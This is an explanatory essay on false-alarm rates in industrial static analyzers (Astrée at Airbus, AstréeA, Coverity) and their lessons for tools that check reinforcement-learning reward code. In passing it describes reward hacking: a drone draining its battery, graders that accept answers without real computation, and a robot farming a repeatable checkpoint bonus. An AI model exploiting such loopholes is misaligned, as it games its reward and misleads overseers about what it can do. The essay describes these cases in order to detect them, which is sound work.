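# What industrial static analysis teaches about false alarms in tools that check reward functions

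## Static analysis, false alarms and reward code

A static analyzer is a program that draws conclusions about other programs from their code, without running them. Companies such as Airbus, Google and Facebook use static analyzers to find faults like divisions by zero, reads past the end of an array, or paths by which an attacker's input reaches a database. The analyzer produces a list of reports, also called alarms, each naming a place in the code that may be faulty. Some of the reports are wrong, and a developer has to study the code to find out which. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which draws on records from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that one false alarm takes ten to twenty minutes of manual inspection on average. False alarms do more harm by reducing engineers' trust in the analyzer. Sadowski, Aftandilian, Eagle and colleagues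 (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, list distrust caused by false positives among the reasons engineers ignore an analyzer's warnings, and an engineer who ignores the warnings misses the correct ones too.

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, a second program called the reward code computes a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. If the reward code contains a mistake, the agent can learn whatever behavior the mistake rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines reward hacking as an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Its example is a drone that earns its reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. A reward checker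 is a tool that examines reward code and reports possible faults before or during training. Engineers would have to read these reports, as they do those from ordinary static analysis, so the history of false alarms in static analysis is directly relevant to building a reward checker.

### How an analyzer reaches a conclusion

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and records the result. A static analyzer instead works out which values each variable could hold at each point in the program, over all inputs at once. There are too many values to list, so the analyzer keeps an approximation, such as the smallest and largest value of each numeric variable.

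*The Astrée Static Analyzer*, École Normale Supérieure's project page for an analyzer of control software written in C, gives a short program that shows how much false alarms depend on the analyzer's approximation. The program records in a variable B whether X is zero, and later divides 1 by X only if B is false, so the division is safe. An analyzer that tracks the range of each variable separately has no record of the link between B and X. It finds zero within the range of X and warns of a division by zero that can never happen. Astrée keeps the link and raises no alarm. An analyzer cannot keep every such link, however, because control programs contain thousands of true-or-false variables and each one doubles the number of combinations to consider.

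Faster computers do not remove the difficulty. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no mechanical method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A perfect detector of divisions by zero would make this possible. One could add a division by zero after the last line of a program that contains no other, and the detector would flag it exactly when the program finishes. Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, so no analyzer for a general-purpose language can be fully automatic, find every fault and raise no false alarms for all programs, though it may manage all three for a particular program.

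### Soundness, precision, recall and base rate

An analyzer is sound if it detects every error of a certain class. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, gives this definition and traces the term to logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments. An analyzer's soundness is limited to the class of errors it covers and depends on stated assumptions. Astrée, for example, covers run-time errors in C programs that use neither recursion nor dynamic memory allocation. A clean result from it rules out a division by zero in flight software, but is not evidence that the software steers the aircraft in the right direction.

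Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since an analyzer that reported every line of every program would be sound. Sound analyzers usually produce false alarms. *In Defense of Soundiness* explains that a sound analysis has to over-approximate to stay tractable, so its result includes behaviors that occur in no actual run, and any of these can trigger a report. Usage of the word "soundness" varies. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, describes soundness proofs as showing that an analysis produces neither false positives nor false negatives, which is a much stronger property than the one defined here.

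Most analyzers are not sound, and the useful measures for them are fractions. Precision is the fraction of reports that are true. Recall is the fraction of real faults that the analyzer reports, so a sound analyzer has a recall of 100 per cent for its class of faults. The base rate is a property of the code, not the analyzer, and is the fraction of checked places that are faulty.

Recall is hard to measure in ordinary software because nobody has the full list of faults. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi (2015), in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, therefore used the Juliet test suite, which consists of small artificial programs with known flaws. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software developed the suite. They ran three commercial analyzers on more than 28,000 of its test cases. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find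 than those that programmers make by accident, so the researchers added three open-source programs as case studies.

### Two measures called "false-positive rate"

People who build analyzers and people who evaluate them use the phrase "false-positive rate" for two different fractions, and the difference can be enormous.

In industry the phrase usually means the false-positive share, which is the fraction of an analyzer's reports that are false, or one minus the precision. The Tencent data in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* contain 328 false reports and 105 true ones, a share of 76 per cent. In statistics the phrase means the chance that the tool reports a correct place in the code, here called the false-alarm probability. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) uses the statistical definition and writes it as FP/(FP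 + TN), where FP is the number of correct places that the tool reports and TN the number that it does not. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi avoid the ambiguity by writing "probability of false alarm".

The invented counts below are for one analyzer run on two codebases. Its recall is 80 per cent and its false-alarm probability is 5 per cent on both, and only the base rate differs.

| | Codebase with few faults | Codebase with many faults |
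|---|---|---|
| Places checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty places (base rate) | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correct places | 980 | 800 |
| True reports | 16 | 160 |
| False reports | 49 | 40 |
| False-alarm probability | 49 of 980 = 5% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| False-positive share | 49 of 65 = 75% | 40 of 200 = 20% |

With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm probability *f*, the false-positive share is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *rb*). This share is the fraction of false reports a developer sees when working through the analyzer's output. It approaches 100 per cent as faults become rarer, even if the analyzer doesn't change. In the codebase with few faults, three in every four reports are false, although a data sheet that lists "5 per cent false positives" could lead a developer to expect one in twenty.

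École Normale Supérieure, which developed Astrée, measures false alarms as a share of the basic operations in a program. It gives typical rates of 10 to 20 per cent for general-purpose analyzers, and points out that even 1 per cent means 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. If that program contained ten real errors and the analyzer found them all, 99 per cent of its reports would be false.

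The measure a source gives depends largely on what could be counted. Computing the false-alarm probability requires a count of the correct places, so every place in the code must already be labelled as correct or faulty. Hermann and colleagues found this probability in only 9 of the papers they surveyed, compared with 43 that gave precision, and they suggest the lack of labelled benchmarks as a possible cause. A company can ask its developers to sort the reports they receive, but it has nobody to label the millions of lines the analyzer did not flag. Company records therefore mostly give the share of reports that are false, and a share measured on one company's code does not apply to reward code unless the base rate and recall are similar.

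### What reward code looks like

Reward code can be as small as a few constants. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) trains an agent to sort an analyzer's warnings into true and false. The agent earns 15 points for a correct decision and loses 15 for a wrong one, with bonuses of 10, 8 or 3 points when an extra test run helped it decide.

Rewards for controlling machines are longer and combine several physical quantities, which gives an agent more to exploit. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) plants such faults. In a simulated data center, the agent can lower a term for momentary energy use by swinging the temperature settings back and forth, while breaking the limits on heat over longer periods. In a treasure-hunting game, the experimenters cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the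 agent gets more reward by staying near the small treasures.

For language models, the reward code is often a grader, a program that marks an answer. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises developers to start with the strongest oracle a task provides. An oracle is any independent way to tell whether an answer is right. For programming tasks it is commonly a test suite, and the grader runs the model's program on a set of inputs and gives a reward if the outputs match. Such a grader is a sizeable program. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists what it may have to do, including parsing the answer, comparing values, running tests and enforcing time limits. The paper also catalogs mistakes in short graders. One accepts the first number anywhere in a mathematical answer, another accepts a program that prints the expected text without computing anything, and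 a third runs only the tests that the model can see.

Ray calls it a "false positive" when a grader accepts a wrong answer. In static analysis terms, this error is a fault in the reward code, so a reward checker that flagged it would be making a true report.

Rewards can be written as small state machines instead of in a general-purpose language, as *Reward Machines* (2020) describes. One example gives a reward of 1 if the agent delivers coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, and 0 otherwise. A tool can examine every state because there are finitely many, so the undecidability result does not apply to the machine itself. It still applies to the labelling function, the code that determines whether the agent has picked up the coffee or stepped on a decoration, if that function is an ordinary program.

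A reward checker could look for errors that are wrong whatever the author intended, such as a division by zero or a grader without a time limit. It would be more valuable if it also found rewards that encourage the wrong behavior, but the code mostly doesn't show what the author intended, which is rarely a problem when checking array bounds. In the treasure game, 1.5 is a legal value, and it is a fault only if the agent is meant to go after the large treasures.

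### A reward function with five reports

This invented function rewards a robot that carries parcels across a simulated warehouse. Each episode (one attempt at the task) lasts 500 steps. After each step, the function receives the state `s` and returns the reward.

```python
SMOOTH = False                      # switched off while tuning

def reward(s):
    r = s.progress / s.energy       # metres gained per joule used
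    if s.at_checkpoint:
        r += 10                     # halfway mark
    if SMOOTH:
        r -= s.jerk                 # discourage jolts
    r -= (s.tilt / 10) ** 4         # tilt in degrees
    if s.hit_person:
        r -= 1000
    return r
```

Suppose that a reward checker produces five reports on it.

| Report | Status |
|---|---|
| Division by zero: `s.energy` can be 0 | True |
| Repeatable bonus: nothing limits the 10 points to one payment | True |
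| Dead branch: `r -= s.jerk` never runs | Disputed |
| Extreme value: the tilt term exceeds 100,000 at 180 degrees | False |
| Outsized penalty: 1,000 points is a hundred times the bonus | Disputed |

The division fails on any step when the motors are off and the robot uses no energy. Ordinary Python then stops with an error. Numerical array libraries may instead return infinity or "not a number", and training continues with that value.

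The author meant to give the bonus once per trip. But the code tests only whether the robot is at the checkpoint, and the simulator does not end the episode there, so a robot that shuffles back and forth at the checkpoint can collect nearly 5,000 points without delivering anything. The report is true, but establishing that requires knowing how the simulator ends an episode and what the author wanted, as well as what the function does.

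At 180 degrees the tilt term is 18 to the fourth power, or 104,976, but the simulator limits the tilt to 20 degrees, where the term is 16. The checker's report is a false alarm of the kind that École Normale Supérieure attributes to missing hypotheses about the environment in which a program runs. An engineer could remove it by giving the checker the 20-degree limit. The same report would be true for a physical robot that can fall over.

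Everyone agrees that the branch is dead. The author switched it off to tune the other terms and regards the report as noise. Sadowski and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a detector of unreachable code got in the way of developers who disabled a block while debugging. A colleague who expects the coming training run to discourage jolts would call the same line a fault. The two disagree about the penalty in a similar way. The author chose 1,000 points so that no saving of time could make up for hitting a person, and the code does that. The colleague may reply that a penalty this large can teach the robot, early in training, to stand still.

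The author therefore counts three of the five reports as false and the colleague counts one, so the tool's false-positive share on the same twelve lines is 60 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on who judges the reports. Google treats a report as a false positive if the developer takes no positive action on it, even if the report is correct.

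## Astrée at Airbus: a sound analyzer brought to zero false alarms

Airbus engineers used Astrée to prove that a program contains no run-time errors, which are operations without a valid result, such as a division by zero, a number too large for its variable, or an access beyond the end of an array. One unexplained alarm leaves the proof unfinished, so Airbus could not let developers decide whether a report deserves action, as Google does. École Normale Supérieure started developing Astrée in November 2001, and its researchers needed two years to reach zero alarms on an Airbus flight-control program. The German company AbsInt has sold the analyzer since 2009.

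### How Astrée covers every execution

Astrée works through a program much like an interpreter, but it tracks a range for each variable instead of a single value. The user supplies the ranges for the sensor inputs. At an assignment, Astrée computes the new range from the old ones. At an "if", it analyzes each branch with the values that satisfy that branch's condition, then merges the results into the smallest range that contains both. A variable that is 0 after one branch and 10 after the other gets the range 0 to 10, even though it never takes the values in between.

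The result is an over-approximation. At every point in the program, the computed ranges contain all the values that can occur in a real run, and usually some that cannot. Astrée then uses these ranges to check each operation that could fail. The extra values can cause false alarms, but they cannot hide an error. For example, if the range of a divisor excludes zero, no run can divide by zero there. If the range includes zero, Astrée raises an alarm, which is false when zero is one of the extra values.

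The main loop of a flight-control program runs for the whole flight, so Astrée looks for a range for each variable that one more pass through the loop would not enlarge. Reaching it in small steps could take millions of passes, so whenever a bound keeps moving, Astrée raises it to the next number in a preset list of increasing thresholds, a shortcut called widening. If no threshold holds, the range grows to the largest number that the variable can store, and Astrée reports a possible overflow.

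### A false alarm from interval bounds

This program reads a number between 0 and 1 and reduces it by a fifth on every pass.

```c
x = sensor;              /* between 0 and 1 */
while (1) {
    x = x - 0.2 * x;
}
```

The last two columns of the table give the range that an analyzer has to keep for all passes so far.

| Passes | Real values of x | Intervals alone | After simplifying to 0.8 * x |
|---|---|---|---|
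| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.64 | −0.4 to 1.04 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.512 | −0.608 to 1.12 | 0 to 1 |

Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent. On the first pass, it subtracts the largest possible value of 0.2x (0.2) from the smallest possible x (0) and gets −0.2, although no single x produces this result. Widening does not help, because for any M, a range from −M to M becomes −1.2M to 1.2M on the next pass. The analyzer therefore warns of an overflow, even though the program's only variable shrinks towards zero.

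The assignment comes from *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003). Their analyzer rewrites the expression as 0.8 * x before computing the range, and adds a margin for rounding errors. One pass then turns the range 0 to 1 into 0 to 0.8, which lies inside the old range, so the analysis of the loop ends without an alarm.

Removing other false alarms takes more than algebra. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, gives the example of a rate limiter, whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but may change by at most 16 per step. Intervals cannot bound the output, because the bound depends on relations between several variables. Astrée can bound it between −261 and 261 with another abstraction, octagons, which stores limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. This range is about twice the true one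 but far too small to cause an overflow, so Astrée no longer raises the alarm.

Digital filters, which smooth sensor signals, required a new abstraction. A simple filter computes its next output as *ax* − *by* + *t*, where *x* and *y* are the last two outputs and *t* is an input term of size at most *T*. Each step rotates the set of possible pairs (*x*, *y*) and shrinks it a little. If the analyzer encloses the set in a box, some corner of the rotated box always sticks out, and the range never settles. An ellipse avoids the problem. Blanchet and colleagues show that, for 0 < *b* < 1 and *a*² < 4*b*, the constraint

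*x*² − *axy* + *by*² ≤ *k*

remains true after every step, provided that *k* ≥ (*T* / (1 − √*b*))². The analyzer then derives limits on *x* from the ellipse. Few kinds of software would repay the work of building this into an analyzer, but flight-control programs contain whole cascades of such filters.

### From 1,200 alarms to none

The researchers studied false alarms to find out which abstractions they needed. They chose a program that had been running for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat every alarm on it as false. The program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global and static variables. The general-purpose analyzer they started from raised 1,200 alarms on it.

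Blanchet and colleagues took sample alarms and traced each computation back to where a range had become too wide. Sometimes the analyzer had the right abstraction but applied it too coarsely, so they refined the rule. Other times, as with the filters, no existing abstraction could express the necessary fact, so they designed one. A single improvement typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds, because a range that is too wide in one place widens every range computed from it. They reduced the total to 11 alarms, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

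The researchers also had to limit the abstractions that required the most computation. One octagon over all 10,000 variables would have been far too slow, so the analyzer used 2,600 small ones, averaging four variables each. Only 400 of these improved the result. For Boolean variables, the researchers first allowed groups of at most four, which removed dozens of false alarms. A broader rule for forming the groups removed more, but it produced some groups of 36 variables and made the analysis very slow. Limiting groups to three variables kept the analysis fast and still precise enough.

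| Program | Lines of C | Running time | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues, starting analyzer | 132,000 | not given | 1,200 |
| The same program, refined analyzer | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 11 |
| Airbus A340 flight control, November 2003 (École Normale Supérieure) | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 |
| Cousot and colleagues, smallest program | 70,000 | 46 min | 0 |
| Cousot and colleagues, medium program | 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 0 |
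| Cousot and colleagues, largest program | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 0 |

Cousot and colleagues do not say which aircraft their three programs belong to. According to École Normale Supérieure, its researchers began extending Astrée to the A380's flight-control code in January 2004, and Airbus put the analyzer into operational use at the end of that year, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. The school does not give the size of the A380 program or the number of alarms.

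The false-positive share would not have shown any of this progress. If the program contains no errors, all 1,200 alarms at the start and all 11 at the end are false, so the share is 100 per cent both times, even though there are far fewer alarms to read.

Testing on a program without errors also shows only how many false alarms an analyzer raises, not whether it finds real errors. To show that the analyzer misses none, the builders rely on a mathematical argument that their ranges leave out no possible value. They also developed the analyzer on the program on which they report alarms falling from 1,200 to 11. The programs of 226,000 and 400,000 lines are stronger evidence, but they too are control software generated from the same kind of specification, and the builders counted the alarms themselves.

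### How Airbus engineers removed 467 alarms

Delmas and Souyris, who were engineers at Airbus in Toulouse, describe in *Astrée* what the work was like for users outside the research team. The program they analyzed had about 200,000 lines of C and over 10,000 global variables, and a full analysis took about six hours.

They began by describing the program's environment to Astrée. They gave a range for every sensor input, stated that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1, and replaced or removed functions written in assembly language. They limited the main loop to 3,600,000 passes, which is ten hours at one pass every ten milliseconds. Without a limit, any counter that goes up by one on each pass could eventually overflow.

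The first analysis produced 467 alarms. Delmas and Souyris recommend the following procedure for dealing with them.

1. Start with alarms in functions that the program uses often, and with those that occur early in the flow of data. Removing them tends to remove others.
2. Read the alarm, which gives the line and columns of the operation, the chain of function calls leading to it, and the range that caused the warning.
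3. Look up the ranges of the variables involved and follow them backwards through the program until one of them widens abruptly. The cause is either a bug or a loss of precision at that place.
4. Copy the suspect code into a small program with the same input ranges. Astrée analyzes it much faster than the full program.
5. Try out options and directives on the small program until the alarm disappears, then transfer the solution to the full program and run the analysis again.

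Many of the 467 alarms originated in one operator, called SYNC. The input of one SYNC ranged from about −5,000 to 6,700, and Astrée computed an output range roughly 200 times as wide. That output fed a second SYNC, whose computed range covered every number the variable could hold. No available setting helped. The engineers sent their small example to the Astrée developers, who found that the analyzer was widening too often and delivered a new version with an option to widen less often. This reduced the number of alarms to 327.

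Many of the remaining alarms pointed to a function that interpolates between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighboring entries, and Astrée could not prove that this difference was never zero. The engineers could see that it never was, because each entry in the table exceeded the one before by more than 1. Astrée had merged all positions in the table into one range and so lost the information that the two entries were neighbors. The engineers added two directives that made Astrée analyze each position separately. This removed all alarms in the function and many in code that used its results, leaving 11.

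At least two of the last 11 alarms were true. In one case, the program checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25 and then divided by their sum. The engineers had declared the registers as inputs that can change at any moment, so the values could drop to zero between the check and the division. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas describe another true alarm from the same program, where the sum of two constants was too large for the variable that stored it. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard does not guarantee it.

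The published accounts of the final result disagree slightly. Delmas and Souyris write that the number of alarms fell to zero, but their companion paper reports this only for false alarms. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010), in *Astrée*, count all 467 alarms as false, which cannot be right if two of them were true. None of the three accounts explains what happened to the other nine of the last 11 alarms, so it is unclear how many were program faults that somebody corrected.

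How much work this took is also only partly known. The alarm counts of 467, 327, 11 and zero imply at least four full analyses, or about a day of computing. Neither Airbus paper reports the engineers' hours. Both papers describe the user as a non-expert, but Souyris and Delmas add that users must understand the principles of the analyzer.

### Why a few alarms were too many

The engineers had to investigate every alarm because they wanted a proof. They could have left a few in place and shown by hand that each was false, but Souyris and Delmas reject this as slow and prone to error. False alarms are not easy to tell from true ones, and anyone who wrongly dismisses a true alarm invalidates the proof without noticing.

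An alarm can also hide others. Suppose a program writes to position i of an array with four entries, where i may be anything from 0 to 10. The next line divides by x, which was set to 1. Astrée reports the write but not the division. After an alarm of this type, it continues the analysis only with the values that cause no error, here 0 to 3, because nobody can predict what a program does after writing outside an array. But the faulty write might overwrite x with zero, so the clean result for the division holds only if the alarm about the write is false.

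Blanchet and colleagues estimate that if 5 per cent of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines led to false alarms, it would take several person-years to show by hand that no error is possible. They do not explain how they reached this estimate, and they have an interest in a more precise analyzer, but the order of magnitude is plausible. At that rate, a program with 100,000 checked operations would yield 5,000 false alarms, which would take about three years of full-time work to review at one hour each.

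Adding information to reach zero false alarms can hide real errors. The directives that split up the table are safe, since they only change how Astrée reasons. Others state assumptions about the outside world, which Astrée accepts unless it can show that they are always false. If an engineer gives too narrow a range for a sensor, Astrée can miss a real error. Kästner and colleagues note that Astrée lists all such assumptions in its report file so that engineers can recheck them when the surroundings change. The 20-degree tilt limit for the warehouse robot would be such an assumption. If someone later raised the limit in the simulator but not in the reward checker, the checker would miss a real fault.

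### The conditions behind the result

The programs made the analysis unusually easy to perfect. They were written in a restricted form of C without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and those in the 2003 paper used pointers only to pass variables to functions. The analyzer could therefore list every variable in advance and analyze a function anew at every call. Ordinary Python constantly allocates memory dynamically, so reward code would avoid dynamic allocation only if people wrote it in a restricted language.

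A generator produced most of the C code. Engineers specified the controls as diagrams of standard operators, such as filters and delays, and the generator translated each operator into a short, fixed piece of code. The work at Airbus went so quickly because these pieces recurred throughout the program, so one correction could remove many alarms. The new widening option removed 140 alarms and the pair of directives removed 316, for a total of 456 out of 467. An engineer could not expect one correction to remove so many alarms in a program where each function is different.

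The programs were also synchronous. A clock starts each pass through the main loop, and the order of all tasks is fixed in advance, so there is only one sequence of operations to analyze. Because the programs shared this structure and the same operators, an abstraction developed for one usually worked for the next.

Delmas and Souyris also tried a program at the edge of the family, which formats messages and does little arithmetic with fractions. Astrée raised few false alarms on it, but one was hard to remove. The program reads from a table whose entries are valid up to position 1,118. Astrée added the largest starting position to the largest number of entries, though the two never occur together, and calculated that the program might read position 1,458. Directives gave Astrée the correct relation between the two numbers, but the alarm remained until Astrée's developers improved how two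 abstractions exchange information.

Airbus engineers could ask Astrée's developers for help whenever they got stuck. Delmas and Souyris conclude that a specialized analyzer needs a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier, in which the customer reveals details of its programs and the supplier keeps adapting the tool. They warn that any change to a program may bring the false alarms back. Kästner and colleagues report that users rarely have to change the settings as a program evolves. Three of those authors worked for AbsInt, which sells Astrée.

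Certification gave Airbus a reason to pay for this work. Verification accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software, according to *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015). Rules that have applied to new software since 2014 allow manufacturers to replace some reviews and tests with a sound analysis. By 2015, Airbus was using Astrée on programs of up to 650,000 lines. It had not yet claimed credit for this with the certification authorities, but planned to do so soon.

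Finally, Astrée's result depended on having a ready-made definition of a run-time error. The C standard already defines which operations are invalid, so nobody had to specify what the aircraft was supposed to do. In reward code, such a definition would help a checker find divisions by zero but not the repeatable checkpoint bonus.

### AstréeA: the same method on concurrent software

Besides flight control software, aircraft run programs for cockpit displays and maintenance. These programs are often concurrent, meaning that several threads share memory and can interrupt one another. AstréeA extends Astrée to such programs. It first analyzes each thread alone and records which values the thread writes to shared variables. It then analyzes every thread again, assuming that the other threads may write those values at any moment, and repeats this until no new values appear.

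Miné and Delmas report alarm counts for five analyses. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Software | Who ran the analysis | Lines of C | Running time | Alarms | Lines per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit application | Researchers | 2.1 million | 24 h | 1,095 | 1,900 |
| Similar application for another aircraft, earlier version | Airbus engineer | 1.9 million | 154 h | 8,573 | 220 |
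| The same, later version | Another engineer | 2.2 million | 160 h | 10,735 | 200 |
| Part of a maintenance application | Engineer with support from the developers | 31,800 | 50 min | 865 | 37 |
| Part of the cockpit display software | Intern | 33,100 | 35 h | 932 | 36 |

No analysis came close to zero alarms. Miné and Delmas consider a more modest goal acceptable for this software, which is less critical than flight control. They aim for one alarm per 500 lines of handwritten code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code, and say they have almost reached it. By their own percentages, however, the first cockpit application had alarms on about one handwritten line in 125 and one generated line in 5,000, which are four times and twice the target rates. The earlier version of the second application had alarms on about one handwritten line in 32 and one generated line in 480.

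The difference in alarms between the two cockpit applications is the best evidence in this record for the value of specializing the analyzer. The second application had eight to ten times as many alarms as the first, although the two are similar in function, structure and size, and both analyses used more than 2,000 directives. Miné and Delmas attribute the difference to the greater effort that went into adapting the analyzer to the first application. The comparison is not controlled, since the programs differ and researchers handled one while engineers handled the other. But alarms on the first application alone fell from more than 12,000 with early versions of AstréeA to 1,095, which supports the same explanation.

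Handwritten code made up only 100,000 of the 2.1 million lines in the first application, but the percentages imply that it produced roughly 800 of the 1,095 alarms. In the maintenance application, which engineers wrote entirely by hand, most of the remaining alarms came from text processing and pointer arithmetic rather than concurrency. Astrée had never needed precise abstractions for either. Some of the other alarms arose where programmers had used ordinary variables as locks, which AstréeA did not recognize.

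The engineers also had to model everything outside the analyzed code. Flight-control programs run directly on the hardware, but the cockpit applications call an operating system. For the first of these applications, the researchers wrote 3,900 lines of simplified C to stand in for 66 system functions. A mistake in this model could hide a real error, as a wrong sensor range could. Checking reward functions would require the same kind of modeling for graders that run a language model's code in a separate environment.

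Several conditions weakened at once in these programs, so the counts cannot show how much each one mattered. Miné and Delmas also do not sort the alarms into true and false. The authors were again a developer of the analyzer and an engineer at the company that used it, but this time they had less success to report. Miné acknowledges in *AstréeA* that the results "are not yet as impressive as those of Astrée" and expects further specialization to improve them. The counts are from 2015 and describe a prototype that Miné and Delmas were then preparing to hand over to a commercial supplier.

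## Coverity: an unsound analyzer sold to hundreds of companies

Unlike Astrée's developers, Coverity's let their analyzer miss faults so that it could run on almost any company's code with few false alarms. The tool began as a research project at Stanford University, and the researchers started selling it in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) reports that about 700 customers had licensed it by December 2009, with more than a billion lines of code among them. Astrée's developers could spend years on one family of programs, but Coverity's staff had to get useful reports within hours from code they had never seen.

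### How the analyzer follows paths

Coverity's analyzer follows one path through a program at a time, whereas Astrée merges the values from two branches into one range where they meet. Along each path, Coverity's analyzer looks for operations that break a rule, such as "release every lock you acquire" or "do not use memory after freeing it". Hallem, Chelf and colleagues (2002), in *A System and Language for Building System-Specific, Static Analyses*, explain the research version with an example, shortened here. The function `kfree` returns a block of memory to the operating system, and reading that block afterwards is a fault. The expression `*w` reads the memory that `w` points to.

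```c
int pick(int *p, int *w, int x) {
    if (x)
        kfree(w);
    if (!x)
        return *w;     /* safe */
    return *p;         /* fault: caller freed p */
}

int caller(int *p, int *w, int x) {
    kfree(p);
    pick(p, w, x);
    return *w;         /* fault if x is not 0 */
}
```

1. The analysis starts in `caller`, because no other function calls it. At `kfree(p)`, it marks `p` as freed.
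2. It follows the call into `pick` and keeps the mark on `p`.
3. At `if (x)`, the path splits. The analyzer first takes the branch on which `x` is not zero, records this fact, and marks `w` as freed.
4. At `if (!x)`, the recorded fact rules out the first `return`, so the analyzer skips it.
5. At `return *p`, it finds the mark on `p` and reports a use of freed memory.
6. It goes back to `if (x)` and takes the other branch. Here `w` is still valid, so `return *w` is safe and the path ends.
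7. Back in `caller`, it keeps every mark that was present at the end of at least one path. One path freed `w`, so the analyzer reports the last line.

Two conditions allow four combinations, but only two of the four can occur here. Without step 4, the analyzer would follow an impossible path and raise a false alarm on the safe line.

Each additional condition can double the number of paths, so the analyzer abandons a path when it reaches a point in the code in a state it has already analyzed there. This shortcut made large programs practical to analyze, but it later caused trouble with customers who wanted the same results from every release of the analyzer.

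### What unsoundness allowed

Coverity's builders could leave out anything that caused many false alarms or made the analysis too complicated. They skipped assembly statements, whole functions and sometimes entire files. *A couple billion lines of code later*, a talk by Chou, Chelf and colleagues from when the company had some 400 customers, describes a crude text substitution that cut passages of assembly code out of a file before the analyzer read it.

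Other omissions were more selective. Hallem and colleagues found that their checker for freed memory raised false alarms when a program passed a freed pointer to a debugging function that only printed it, or passed the address of a freed variable to a function that gave the variable a new value. They suppressed both kinds by adding eight lines to the checker. A sound analyzer would have required proof that such calls were harmless.

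Hallem and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that finding 1,000 faults of some class improves a system more than finding all ten violations of a single rule. Xie and colleagues weigh missed faults, computing time and the user's time against each other. They expected sound analyzers to succeed mainly where one missed fault could be catastrophic. Airbus fits that description, although it was already using Astrée when they wrote this in 2005.

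Coverity's builders never published an estimate of how many faults their analyzer missed. Users complain about false alarms but don't notice missing reports. For more than nine months, a mistake in the early research version made it ignore most uses of arrays. Chou and colleagues add that every change to remove a false alarm may make the analyzer miss a real fault, and that they preferred to make such changes anyway.

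### The 30 and 20 per cent figures

Coverity sold its product through trials. A salesperson and an engineer visited a potential customer, and the engineer typically ran the analyzer in the morning and presented the reports that afternoon. The code could be millions of lines long, which left no time to remove false alarms before the meeting. The engineer had to explain any report on the spot, despite having built neither the analyzer nor the customer's software.

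According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, false positives above 30 per cent "easily cause problems", because people ignore the tool and true reports get lost among the false ones. The builders aimed for less than 20 per cent in what they called "stable" checkers. When they had to choose, they usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more faults. They do not define their percentages, but the context suggests they mean the share of reports that are false positives. In *Static Analysis Tools in Industry*, Chou (2011), one of the company's founders, also gives a typical rate below 20 per cent for the product as delivered.

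The builders published no measurement to support the 30 per cent figure, such as an experiment that gave similar teams different proportions of false alarms and recorded when they stopped reading the reports. The figure comes from the experience of a vendor whose sales depended on one meeting, and the builders warn against drawing lessons from a single data point. A proportion of false alarms that ruins a first meeting might be acceptable to a team that has already used the tool to find serious faults.

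Other people's tolerance for false reports also varied widely. Chou and colleagues mention users who accepted 70 per cent false reports, and security specialists who accepted even more. In a blog post, O'Callahan (2017) describes people in various projects working through "reams of false positives" in case some reports were real. A former developer of Google's Closure Compiler (2019) says the typical limit at Google is 10 per cent. The share people tolerate probably depends on who reads the reports and how much harm a missed fault would do.

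The Stanford researchers did publish counts of true and false reports for some of their early checkers. The counts below come from *System-specific static bug finding*, by Engler, Chou and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Fault that the checker looks for | True reports | False reports | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program uses a pointer, then tests whether it is null | 102 | 4 | 4% |
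| Program finds that a pointer is null, then uses it | 79 | 26 | 25% |
| Program repeats a null test whose result it already knows | 24 | 10 | 29% |
| Program uses memory after a function that seems to free it | 23 | 11 | 32% |

Together, the four checkers have a false-positive share of 18 per cent, which is below Coverity's target, but three of them exceed the target individually. A target for the whole product would therefore let one checker with very few false positives offset several with too many. Chou describes a stricter procedure for new checkers. The developers ran a rough version on open-source programs, inspected a sample of the reports, and refined the checker until it raised few false alarms, or discarded it if they could not.

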